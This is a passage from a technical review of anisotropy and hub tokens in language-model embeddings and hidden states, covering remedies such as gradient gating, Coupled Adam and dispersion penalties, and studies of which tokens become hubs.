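Their second, more general result is that if uniformly negative directions exist and the average of 1 − p_N is below exp(−4γ(V − 1)/V²), the optimum lies among those directions and is infinitely long. For γ = 1 and a vocabulary of V = 10,000, the threshold is 0.9996, so a word's average predicted probability must exceed 0.0004. That is four times an equal share, and at most a quarter of the vocabulary can exceed it. For a rare word, 1 − p_N is even closer to 1 than the threshold is. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless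 take the threshold's closeness to 1 as a sign that the condition is easy to meet, especially for rare words. They report that many low-frequency words met it in trained models, but those models would then have to predict such words far more often than they occur.

The penalty can also miss near-duplicates, regardless of either theorem, because it depends only on the average direction. The vectors (−3, 0.05), (−3, −0.05), (3, 0.05) and (3, −0.05) have an average direction of zero, the best possible value, yet they form two pairs whose members are only 0.1 apart.

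## What do training experiments show about the cause of anisotropy?

The output vectors of rare tokens drift roughly opposite to the average hidden state, as expected from the softmax gradient, but the drift may also have other causes. To separate the causes, researchers change one part of training and measure the resulting vectors. Most of these experiments study embedding matrices, usually tied ones. Others study hidden states, and much of the dispute about anisotropy comes from applying results about embeddings to hidden states, or the reverse.

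### Penalising similar directions

The earliest of these remedies was the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues, which they tested on the tied embedding matrix of a translation model. The penalty raised the model's BLEU score from 27.3 to 28.38 for English to German, and by 0.93 points for German to English. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches human reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a language model trained on the small data set WikiText-2, the penalty lowered perplexity by 2.0 points. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

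Spreading out the token directions therefore helped, but this doesn't explain why they had been so similar, because the penalty applies to every token and would counteract a shared direction whatever its cause.

### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens. They trained a six-layer language model on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia text, and split the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30% of the tokens), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. They trained all the embedding vectors in one run and froze those of the rare tokens at their random starting values in another. They measured isotropy with I(W), which is 1 if every direction gives the same softmax sum.

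| Tokens | I(W), all trained | I(W), rare frozen | Perplexity, all trained | Perplexity, rare frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.426 | 0.840 | 16.58 | 16.48 |
| Medium | 0.286 | 0.651 | 224.24 | 233.92 |
| Rare | 0.198 | 0.831 | 813.76 | 3,017.53 |
| All | 0.293 | 0.739 | 20.77 | 20.78 |

The rare group's high score after freezing is unsurprising, because random vectors have no preferred direction. But freezing a fifth of the vocabulary also made the rest far more isotropic. Yu and colleagues then varied the step at which they unfroze the rare tokens. Whenever training of the rare tokens began, their I(W) dropped steeply. The I(W) of the frequent tokens dropped afterwards, and the cosines between rare and frequent tokens rose. Since the timing of the drop changed with the unfreezing step, the rare tokens very likely caused it. A token's gradient depends on the other tokens only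 through the hidden states and its own predicted probability, so the rare tokens must affect the frequent ones through one of these.

To find out which part of training was responsible, Yu and colleagues split a rare token's gradient into three parts:

- a pull towards the hidden states for which the token is correct;
- a push away from hidden states whose correct token is not rare;
- a push away from hidden states whose correct token is another rare one.

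Switching off only the push from other rare tokens' hidden states hardly changed the geometry. I(W) was 0.317, compared with 0.293 in normal training, and the perplexity of rare tokens was 645. Also switching off the push from non-rare tokens' hidden states cut that perplexity almost tenfold and raised I(W). The harm therefore comes from the push that rare tokens receive while the model is learning to predict common ones.

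### Gating the push

Yu and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, adaptive gradient gating. It counts how often each token appeared over the last pass through the data and multiplies the push on a rare token by that token's average number of appearances per training step, so a token that appears once in 100 steps gets 1% of the normal push. A second gate weakens the push that the rarest tokens receive from somewhat less rare ones. The method leaves the pull towards a token's own contexts at full strength.

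In a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 medium architecture, again trained on WikiText-103, the method raised I(W) from 0.377 to 0.813. Without the first gate, I(W) was 0.367, so the push from common tokens accounts for nearly all of the effect. The cosines between word vectors also agreed better with human similarity ratings. On the MEN benchmark, the rank correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51, while perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75. That fall overstates the improvement, because rare-token perplexity covers only positions where a rare token is correct, so it improves if the model gives rare tokens more probability everywhere. The model with gating predicted more distinct rare tokens than the human-written test text contains (345 against 300), and its perplexity on frequent tokens was slightly worse, at 13.35 instead of 13.30. As the last section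 explained, the drift helps keep the scores of rare tokens low, and gating probably weakens this effect.

In English-to-German translation, gating reached 28.70 BLEU with the base model and 29.81 with a larger one. The cosine penalty reached 28.38 and 28.94, and the unmodified models 27.30 and 28.40. These figures come from different papers, so the small differences between the remedies are not very informative.

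### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute anisotropy to the larger steps Adam takes for rare tokens, and they tested this explanation by changing how the optimiser updates the embedding matrix. For each entry in the matrix, standard Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradients. Coupled Adam replaces each token's v with the average v across the whole vocabulary.

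In the three-token example from the last section, standard Adam shifted the mean by η/3 in each coordinate. Where the hidden state is 1, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, and the average v across the three tokens on the first step is 0.058. Coupled Adam divides all three gradients by √0.058 ≈ 0.24, so the tokens move by +1.37η, −1.00η and −0.37η. These changes sum to zero, so the mean does not move.

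Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimiser for the embedding matrix. The table lists results for standard Adam first, then Coupled Adam. The similarity score is the correlation between the model's cosine similarities and human ratings of word pairs, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean-norm ratio | Similarity score | Test loss |
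|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.57 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

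The shift nearly disappeared in every pair. This is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each token causes most of the shift in tied embedding matrices, because the two models in each pair did not differ in any other way. The similarity scores also improved greatly, although subtracting the mean vector from the standard matrices after training might produce part of the same gain.

The benefit for prediction is much smaller. With Coupled Adam, the two larger models did slightly worse on less data and slightly better, by 0.001 and 0.002, on four times as much. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained each large model only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. A model can evidently predict well even when its token vectors share a large component.

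They also trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model using SGD with momentum, which has no second-moment estimate v. As the theory predicts, the mean-norm ratio stayed at 0.01 to 0.02. After 20 billion tokens, the loss was 3.00, between Coupled Adam (2.97) and standard Adam (3.03). SGD needed a separately tuned learning rate for the embeddings, 300 to 400 times higher.

Coupled Adam did not remove the shift completely. The mean-norm ratio reached 0.14 in the largest model with the most data. The proof that the updates sum to zero covers only the table's output role. In a tied table, gradients from the input role also move the vectors, and these need not cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this explains the remaining shift, but did not train an untied model to check.

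In another test, they made Coupled Adam's steps almost six times larger. I(W) fell from 0.83 to 0.01, although the mean-norm ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06 and the loss barely changed. The main change was that the vectors grew from an average length of about 4 to about 22, which lowers I(W). Some of the improvement in I(W) that Yu and colleagues found after freezing or gating may likewise come from shorter vectors. The better similarity ratings in their gating experiment can't be explained this way, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

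### Batch size and weight decay

Geometry can also change a great deal when the data and the optimiser stay the same. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 small models with different settings and measured the unembedding matrices. Larger batches, which average the gradient over more text before each step, led to a higher effective rank. Kulkarni's team thinks this is because common tokens dominate the gradient in small batches, where rare tokens contribute seldom and inconsistently.

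Weak weight decay lowered the effective rank and tended to go with high cosines between output vectors. A single step of weight decay shrinks all vectors equally and changes no cosine, as described in the last section, but over a whole run decay also makes the effects of old updates fade. The shared push on rare tokens is strongest early on, while the model still gives them far too much probability. Strong decay may gradually erase that early drift while later gradients renew the useful differences between vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues offer another explanation, that decay evens out how fast different vectors turn during training.

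The settings that gave the highest effective rank did not always give the lowest loss. The two smallest model sizes, with 4 and 8 million non-embedding parameters, had their lowest loss with weak decay, even though their effective rank was low. Very large batches gave a higher loss than medium ones, even though effective rank kept rising with batch size.

Pythia-14M's loss rose towards the end of training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix fell sharply. Earlier researchers blamed the fall in rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither problem appeared. When they then trained it on less data with small batches, the effective rank fell substantially but the loss did not rise. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to make a small model deteriorate.

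### Training on a sphere

The experiments so far let token vectors grow to any length. In *Keep your distance*, Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025) instead kept every vector at length 1 in the embedding matrix of the decoder, the part of a translation model that generates the output. The decoder used the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Each training step discards the part of the gradient that would change a vector's length and moves the vector along the surface of the unit sphere. Training can then no longer lower a rare token's scores by making its vector ever longer.

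Another experiment added a dispersion penalty, which spreads the vectors over the sphere. One version, sliced dispersion, picks a random circle around the sphere, projects the vectors onto it, and nudges their angles towards even spacing. This takes much less computation than comparing all pairs of tokens.

Tokarchuk and colleagues report 1 − ‖m‖, where m is the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. The average cosines below are ‖m‖², computed from their figures. The smallest angle in this table is between the two most similar tokens.

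| Decoder embeddings | Languages | Average cosine | Smallest angle | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Romanian–English | 0.66 | 0.2° | 31.4 |
| On the sphere | Romanian–English | 0.18 | 0.1° | 32.2 |
| On the sphere, sliced dispersion | Romanian–English | below 0.001 | 25° | 32.4 |
| Unconstrained | English–German | above 0.999 | below 0.1° | 33.1 |
| On the sphere | English–German | 0.35 | 0.1° | 33.7 |
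| On the sphere, sliced dispersion | English–German | below 0.001 | 13° | 33.5 |

Fixing the length of the token vectors removed much of the shared direction but left at least one pair of tokens almost identical. Only sliced dispersion separated the closest pair, so a shared direction and near-duplicate tokens can need different remedies. In the unconstrained models, Tokarchuk and colleagues saw the vectors of rare words collapse onto their nearest neighbours. Training on the sphere made the gradients of rare words about ten times larger, which they think helped keep those words apart.

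Judged by its average cosine, the embedding matrix of the unconstrained English–German model had collapsed almost completely, yet the model scored only 0.6 points below the model on the sphere. The small differences around the shared vector must have been enough to tell the words apart. Sliced dispersion spread the embeddings most widely but scored slightly below the sphere alone on English-to-German translation.

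### Dispersing embeddings or hidden states

In *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*, Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of applying dispersion to different parts of a translation model. They trained models on 34 million English–German sentence pairs, applying sliced dispersion either to the decoder's embedding matrix or to its last hidden states. For the embedding matrix, they sampled only from the rarer half of the vocabulary.

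In English-to-German translation with the larger of two model sizes, dispersing the embeddings raised the BLEU score from 31.7 to 32.6 on one test set and from 41.9 to 42.6 on another. Dispersing the hidden states left the score at 31.7 on the first test set and lowered it to 41.6 on the second. The gain from dispersing the embeddings was largest for rare tokens. The unmodified model never correctly produced tokens with a frequency below 100, whereas the model with dispersed embeddings produced some of them. From German to English, BLEU changed little.

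The last hidden states showed no clear collapse before the researchers dispersed the embeddings. Afterward, they became more alike, with higher cosines and fewer effective dimensions, even though translation improved. Lower anisotropy in the embedding matrix can thus accompany higher anisotropy in the hidden states, so a remedy's effect on one embedding table is weak evidence of its effect on the rest of the model.

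The same study includes a case of true collapse. Some translation models predict the vector of the next word instead of a probability for each word, and their loss is 1 minus the cosine between the predicted and correct vectors. When training could also change the word vectors, the average cosine went to 1 and the BLEU score to 0, because the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make all the vectors identical. Adding sliced dispersion prevented the collapse and gave 33.2 BLEU from German to English. Freezing the word vectors worked as well or better, with 33.9 for random vectors and 36.6 for vectors from an ordinary model trained with dispersion.

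The cosine loss pulls towards the correct word but does not push away from wrong ones. The push in the softmax loss makes rare tokens drift together, but it also usefully keeps words that do occur from all ending up in the same place.

### Anisotropic hidden states without rare tokens

If rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy, models without a large token vocabulary should not have it. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested this by measuring the average cosine between hidden states at every layer of several models that read characters or bytes instead of tokens. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to have even higher cosines than those that predicted words or word pieces.

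Using bytes doesn't entirely remove the problem of rare outputs. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and others are rare. Models for sound and images are a better test. Godey and colleagues found an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of three kinds of speech model. Whisper outputs text and so has a token vocabulary, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are trained on audio alone. Most of the image models with attention were also anisotropic, though MiT was not. Image models based on convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels through fixed filters, were mostly isotropic.

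This comparison points to attention as a cause, but the existing models it covers differ in many other ways. Godey and colleagues therefore also tested a single untrained transformer layer. To imitate a shared drift, they added the same vector to all its inputs and varied the vector's length. The outputs had slightly higher cosines than the inputs at every length. As the added vector grew, attention also became sharper, with each position putting more of its weight on a few others. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that such tests leave out training.

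The 2024 version also follows a BERT model through training. Attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, takes the dot product of each query with every key, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. During training, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, and attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues conclude that the need for sharp attention may drive the drift.

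The algebra of the softmax weakens part of this explanation. Write a query as q̄ + q′ and a key as k̄ + k′, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. Their dot product is then

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′.

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. Aligning the average query with the average key changes only q̄ · k̄, so it can't sharpen attention by itself. A long average query can sharpen attention through q̄ · k′, which raises the scores of the same positions for every query. But BERT adds a learned bias to its queries, so a layer could produce a long average query even if its hidden states averaged zero. Sharp attention therefore doesn't require anisotropic hidden states, though it may make them more likely.

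### The dispute over "inherent"

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found a counterexample in the large Pythia models, which have isotropic embedding spaces. They found that training adjusts the final LayerNorm of these models towards isotropy. They also followed anisotropic models through training, and these did not develop as earlier theories had predicted.

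"Embedding space" can mean the token embeddings or the hidden states, but LayerNorm acts on hidden states, so the finding about it must concern the last hidden states. LayerNorm could have this effect because its learned bias can cancel a vector that all hidden states share. The explanation for the embedding matrices is probably different. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the greater isotropy of the large Pythia models to their separate input and output tables. But the small Pythia models also have separate tables, so this can't fully explain the difference.

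Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers in the strict sense, since the image model MiT is an isotropic transformer. The weaker claim that models with attention tend to have anisotropic hidden states in at least some layers could still be true. An isotropic last layer doesn't contradict it, because earlier layers may still be anisotropic. Neither claim conflicts with the Coupled Adam experiments, which explain a shift in the embedding matrix but not what later layers do with it.

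### Frequent tokens and flat directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, emphasise frequent tokens instead of rare ones. They first averaged each token's input embedding over many checkpoints of a training run, excluding the initial phase, and measured how far the embedding deviated from that average. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens deviated less, and the correlation between distance and log frequency was about −0.5. Adam's enlarged steps for rare tokens could produce the same pattern.

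Bernas and colleagues' theory assumes that the vectors around any point lie close to a smooth curved surface, which is almost flat near that point. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the circle takes a point only 0.005 away from the tangent line. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs, so the flat directions, where the inputs vary most, get much larger updates than the curved ones. The layer then relies more on the flat directions, which strengthens their gradients further. Bernas and colleagues argue that this concentrates representations in a few directions early in training, especially for frequent tokens, whose vectors stay close to their average.

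Researchers tested the theory on hidden states and gradients from ten models. They used the main directions of variation among early hidden states as a stand-in for the flat directions, then compared the gradient's strength per dimension in those directions with its strength in the same number of other directions. In the last layer of OLMo-1B, the gradient was 66 times as strong in the stand-in directions during the first 30% of training and 27 times as strong during the last 30%. In EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 21 to 1.6.

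Large ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gradient contains the hidden states as a factor. It therefore tends to be large in directions where the hidden states vary a lot, even if the error signals are random and no curved surface exists. The comparison directions matched the main ones in number but not in variance. A fairer comparison would divide the gradient in each direction by the variation of the hidden states in that direction.

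Bernas and colleagues analysed existing training runs without changing how any model learned. EuroBERT comes closest to a natural experiment, because its developers balanced the languages in its training data, which should weaken the effect of frequency. The correlation between frequency and straying was only about −0.2 in the smaller version and slightly positive in the larger one. Both versions also had less concentrated gradients than the models that predict the next token. But EuroBERT learned to fill in masked words, so the different training task may explain these results just as well as the balanced data.

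## Which tokens are hubs in language models?

Both frequent and rare tokens can be hubs, depending on what is compared. When researchers count which tokens a model most often rates as likely to come next, the hubs are words such as "the" and "and". When they compare token vectors with one another, the hubs are mostly unusual strings, such as a line break followed by 43 spaces.

The fullest evidence comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 short passages, or contexts, from each of three text collections: Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and Pile10k, a sample of the text on which Pythia trained. Each context was 20 words long and could begin or end mid-sentence. With k = 10, they built three kinds of neighbour list:

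- context with token: the ten most probable next tokens for each context;
- context with context: the ten contexts with the nearest last-layer hidden states;
- token with token: the ten tokens with the nearest output vectors.

In all three, a hub is a point with an in-degree of at least 100.

### Probability distance

Nielsen and colleagues treat predictions as neighbour lists by defining the probability distance between a context x and a token y as 1 − p(y | x). A token with a probability of 0.9 is at distance 0.1. Ranking tokens by this distance, nearest first, gives the same order as ranking them by their dot products with the context's hidden state, largest first.

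They then prove that these distances do not concentrate as the dimension grows. Distances concentrate when their variance, divided by their squared mean, goes to zero. Since the probabilities over a vocabulary of v tokens add up to 1, the mean distance is always 1 − 1/v. In the three-token example from the first section, the distances are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and their mean is 2/3. The variance is

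average over contexts of (1/v) Σⱼ (p(yⱼ | x) − 1/v)².

The dimension doesn't appear in either expression. With a fixed vocabulary, the variance can go to zero only if the model's probabilities become uniform in practically every context, which won't happen in a model that predicts well.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem. The sum in the variance can't exceed 1, so with 50,000 tokens the standard deviation is at most 0.45% of the mean. The Gaussian points of length 1 in 768 dimensions had a relative spread of 1.8%, so by this measure probability distances are even more tightly packed. Unlike with the Gaussian points, though, a few tokens in each context can be much closer than the rest. The theorem rules out one explanation for hubs but, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out hubs themselves.

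### Prediction hubs are frequent tokens

The predictions have very strong hubs. The k-skewness was above 40 for every model on every collection, and at least one token always had an in-degree above 10,000. For Pythia on Pile10k, 540 tokens, about 1% of the vocabulary, were hubs, and they filled 65% of the places in the top-ten lists. The largest hub was among the ten most probable tokens for 11,715 contexts, or 23% of the total.

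The models' k-skewness differs mainly because their vocabularies differ in size. It was 41 to 45 for Mistral (about 32,000 tokens), 50 to 58 for the three models with about 50,000 tokens, and 87 to 90 for Llama (128,256 tokens). When hubs are this dominant, adding tokens that never enter a list multiplies k-skewness by roughly the square root of the factor by which the vocabulary grows. Enlarging Pythia's vocabulary to the size of Llama's in this way would raise its k-skewness on Pile10k from 53 to about 85, close to Llama's 87. The number of hubs ranged only from 493 to 547 across all models and collections.

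A model that ignored the context would list the same ten tokens every time and, with Pythia's vocabulary, have a k-skewness of about 71. "The" and "and" are plausible next words in very many places in English text, so a score of 53 doesn't mean that a model is using the context badly.

The largest hubs on Pile10k include the line break, the comma, "the" and "and". More frequent hubs also tend to have higher in-degree. The rank correlation was at least 0.63 for every model when Nielsen and colleagues counted frequencies in the dataset that supplied the contexts. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, it was 0.71 with frequencies from Pile10k but 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus. The researchers conclude that the hubs adapt to the kind of text.

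That contrast exaggerates the adaptation, because Bookcorpus is entirely in lower case, so a token such as "The" has a frequency of zero there even if a model often predicts it on other text. A fairer comparison uses the model's own training data. For OLMo, the correlation was 0.74 with frequencies from Pile10k and 0.66 with those from its training data, and the gaps on the other two collections were 0.05 and 0.09. The hubs do adapt, but they mostly reflect which tokens are common in general.

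Models' top guesses were more often right when they were prediction hubs, in all 15 combinations of model and collection. On Pile10k, for example, Pythia's top guess was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. This fits the view that prediction hubs are harmless, but it doesn't show that favouring them improves predictions, since common function words may be easier to guess.

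### How the prediction hubs develop

Nielsen and colleagues also examined earlier training checkpoints of Pythia. At step 512, its predictions on Pile10k already had a k-skewness of 61, and the largest hub was in 47% of the lists, twice its final share. The correlation with frequency strengthened later, rising on Bookcorpus from 0.39 at step 512 to 0.62 at step 4,000 and 0.72 at the end of training.

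They suggest that the model may have an intrinsic bias towards hubs and learn only later which tokens to favour. But by step 512 Pythia had already trained on about a billion tokens, so the early hubs could also have been learned. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the unembedding matrix along which a token's position matches the logarithm of its frequency. In untrained Pythia models, no direction matched better than chance allows, but within a few hundred training steps one reproduced the frequencies well.

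A hidden state can then be split into a component along this direction, with strength λ, and a remainder. The probability of a token becomes proportional to

(its frequency)^λ × (a factor that depends on the remainder).

At λ = 1 the frequency component counts fully, and at λ = 0 it contributes nothing. In Llama models, λ was high at the start of an article and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped back up when they spliced in a different article. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 it fell slightly below zero, which lowers the scores of common tokens. Nielsen and colleagues used contexts of only 20 words, so prediction hubs may well be weaker in longer texts. Frequency can still play a part at λ = 0, because the rest of the score can also favour frequent tokens if the output vectors are anisotropic.

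Many models also use a few coordinates of the last hidden state for this purpose. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, identified coordinates with extreme values in at least half of all contexts. Pythia-12B has 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. With all the other coordinates set to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens over 50,000 contexts and chose " the" 15,272 times. When the 36 were set to zero instead, the number of different tokens rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing 36 random coordinates changed almost nothing.

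These coordinates work like a constant bonus for common tokens. Even where Pythia-12B correctly predicted " States", they raised the score of " the" by about 5, but the other coordinates outweighed them. The rest of the model has learned to compensate for the bonus, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the bonus is useful in itself. Only five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues tested clearly used extreme coordinates this way. OPT-13B did not, yet the smaller OPT-6.7B has as many prediction hubs as the other models, so there must be other ways to produce them.

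Prediction hubs seem to be even stronger inside the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used converters trained in earlier research to turn each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed nearly 80% of those early predictions.

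### Hubs among contexts

When Nielsen and colleagues compare contexts with one another, they find a different kind of hub, which they call a nuisance hub because it is near many contexts that it doesn't resemble in meaning. Pythia's largest hub on Pile10k was a fragment about packing problems that cites several papers. It was a near neighbour of a passage about a former communication student in Rio and another about land handed over to a church.

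Under Euclidean distance, these hubs were much smaller than the prediction hubs. The largest in-degree was 887 for Pythia on Pile10k and 2,723 for Mistral. In OLMo, no context on any collection had an in-degree above 239.

Pythia had no hubs of this kind at step 512, when k-skewness was between 1.4 and 1.7. By step 64,000 it had 484 hubs on Pile10k and a k-skewness of 45, which fell to 12 by the end of training. The hidden states had the same number of dimensions throughout, so dimensionality alone can't explain the hubs. Training must have changed how the hidden states were distributed.

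### Hubs among output vectors

The token-with-token comparison uses the unembedding matrix. All five models have strong hubs under Euclidean distance, with k-skewness between 28 and 134:

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Hubs, vectors scaled to length 1 | Among the largest Euclidean hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 213 | line breaks followed by 4 to 43 spaces |
| OLMo | 182 | 2 | "remn", "glimp", "supernat" |
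| OPT | 121 | 131 | padding and mask tokens, control characters |
| Mistral | 92 | 42 | Russian month names |
| Llama | 154 | 157 | brackets joined to line breaks |

In OPT, the largest hub was among the ten nearest neighbours of 99% of the vocabulary; in Llama, the figure was 59%. Padding, mask and placeholder tokens are hubs largely because they are almost never the correct next token, as the next section explains.

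Nielsen and colleagues describe most of the hubs as "junk" tokens, but the label doesn't quite fit Mistral, whose five largest Euclidean hubs include the Russian words for September, October and February. These are ordinary words that look like junk only because the study's text collections are in English. They are still nuisance hubs if they are near thousands of unrelated tokens, but looking odd beside English text isn't evidence that they are.

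The correlation with frequency disappears in this comparison. Under Euclidean distance it ranged from −0.45 to 0.05, and for Pythia on Pile10k it was −0.20. Rare tokens are evidently still much more likely to become hubs, but among rare tokens, frequency doesn't predict which will be the largest hubs. The correlation doesn't measure how likely a token is to become a hub, because it covers only tokens that are already hubs, and most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in Pile10k. For Llama, all the hubs had the same frequency within WikiText-103 and within Bookcorpus, so the correlation was undefined for both. A token that is absent from a small English collection, such as the Russian name of a month, may still be common in a model's training data.

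Distance concentration doesn't explain the pattern well. Nielsen and colleagues judged concentration by whether there was a gap between zero and the smallest distance. All five models have Euclidean hubs, but only Pythia and OPT had this gap, while OLMo, Mistral and Llama did not. But the missing gap is weak evidence against concentration. Llama's tokens form over eight billion pairs, and a few near-identical pairs can fill the gap even if nearly all other distances are similar.

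Scaling the vectors to length 1 leaves only two small hubs in OLMo, unlike in the other models. OLMo's Euclidean hubs therefore depend on differences in length, while those in the other models depend at least partly on direction.

Hubs based on direction can appear later in training than hubs based on Euclidean distance. With vectors scaled to length 1, Pythia had no hubs at steps 512, 4,000 and 16,000, eight at step 64,000, and 213 when training ended at step 143,000. Under Euclidean distance, it already had 849 at step 512.

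Nielsen and colleagues also ranked the tokens by the dot product of their output vectors. By this measure, Llama's largest hubs were pieces of program code such as "HeaderCode" and "GuidId", and Pythia's were fragments such as "neighb" and "acknow". The dot product is larger for long vectors and for vectors that point in the shared direction, so a rare token that has drifted far in that direction with the others will probably have a high dot product with many of them.

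### Punctuation hubs in input embeddings

Hu built threshold graphs, which link tokens with similar vectors, from the embedding matrices of six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. A token had 1.4 to 2.6 links on average. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contained no letter or digit. They were closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks or carriage returns, combinations that are common in program code.

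The result covers about four separate embedding tables, because the six models include two closely related pairs. One pair is Llama-3.1-8B and a further-trained version of it, and the other two models share the base model Qwen3-8B-Base. Further training hardly changed the embeddings. The average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was 0.988 in the Llama pair and 0.995 in the Qwen pair.

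The degrees have a heavy tail, with the number of tokens with k links falling roughly as k to the power −2.19, so tokens with twice as many links are about 4.6 times rarer. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance have a similar tail, as the section on counting edges described. The tokens with the most links are punctuation, which the Gaussian comparison doesn't explain. One likely reason is that tokenizers store many slight variants of the same piece of code, such as a bracket and semicolon followed by different line breaks. If these variants have similar vectors, they all link to one another.

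The Gaussian data don't reproduce how the real graphs break up into small groups. Part of the reason is that 34 to 45% of the smaller groups consist entirely of tokens that differ only in capitals or surrounding spaces. But merging each set of these variants into one point barely helped. The largest connected group then held 3 to 12% of the points, compared with 22 to 63% in Gaussian data merged the same way. Restricting the graph to tokens with letters gave a similar result. The fragmentation must therefore come from structure beyond the mean and covariance, though Hu doesn't determine what the remaining groups have in common.

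Links in this graph are poor predictors of which token comes next. Only 0.07 to 9.1% of consecutive token pairs in generated text were linked, and in five of the six models, the share was higher when the same tokens were shuffled. Slightly rotating Qwen3-8B's embeddings removed 92% of the links without disrupting its text. A bracket can therefore be a hub among the input embeddings without being a hub among the predictions.

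### "Magnets" are not hubs

Hu also cites *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) when referring to hub tokens that organise their neighbours and change across layers. The "magnets" in that paper are different from hubs, because they are hidden states in a particular text and the paper has no neighbour lists.

To test whether a token is a magnet, the researchers take its cosine similarity with every token in the text, including itself, and fit a straight line that predicts the tokens' vector lengths from these cosines. The magnet's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains, with a sign added. The sign is positive if more similar tokens have longer vectors (an "attracting" magnet) and negative if they have shorter ones (a "repelling" magnet). Suppose "The" has cosines of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 with itself, "was" and "movie", and their vector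 lengths are 1, 2 and 3. The points lie exactly on a falling line, so "The" is a repelling magnet with a strength of −1.

They ran 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B. In models that can't look ahead, later words don't affect a token's hidden state, so the researchers entered each paragraph twice and analysed the second copy.

In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was", along with punctuation. The correlation between a token's signed strength and whether it was a content word reached 0.8. In the middle layers, many magnets switched sign, and in Gemma they did so several times. By the last layers, one sign dominated in every model except Qwen.

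The terms "attracting" and "repelling" describe a correlation, not a force. If function words have short embeddings that point in similar directions, while content words have longer ones that point elsewhere, every function word will count as repelling. This may happen in GPT-2, where Quemy found that frequent tokens tend to have shorter input embeddings (a rank correlation of −0.46).

Removing magnets from BERT considerably reduced its accuracy. Replacing strong repelling magnets with zeros at the first layer cut accuracy at labelling parts of speech to 7%, compared with 74% after the same number of random replacements. Removing strong attracting magnets at the last layer cut accuracy at judging sentiment to 70%, compared with 90% for random ones. These tests show that the words matter, but they don't establish that their magnetism does, because a zero erases everything a hidden state encodes.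 Liu, Srinivasan and Penn did not run the same test on question answering because a model can't give an answer whose words have been deleted from the text.

### Why the studies find different hubs

| Study | Vectors | How tokens are compared | Tokens that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | hidden states and output vectors | ten most probable per context | "the", "and", comma |
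| Nielsen and colleagues | output vectors | ten nearest tokens | rare tokens and fragments |
| Hu | input embeddings | cosine above a cutoff | brackets joined to line breaks |
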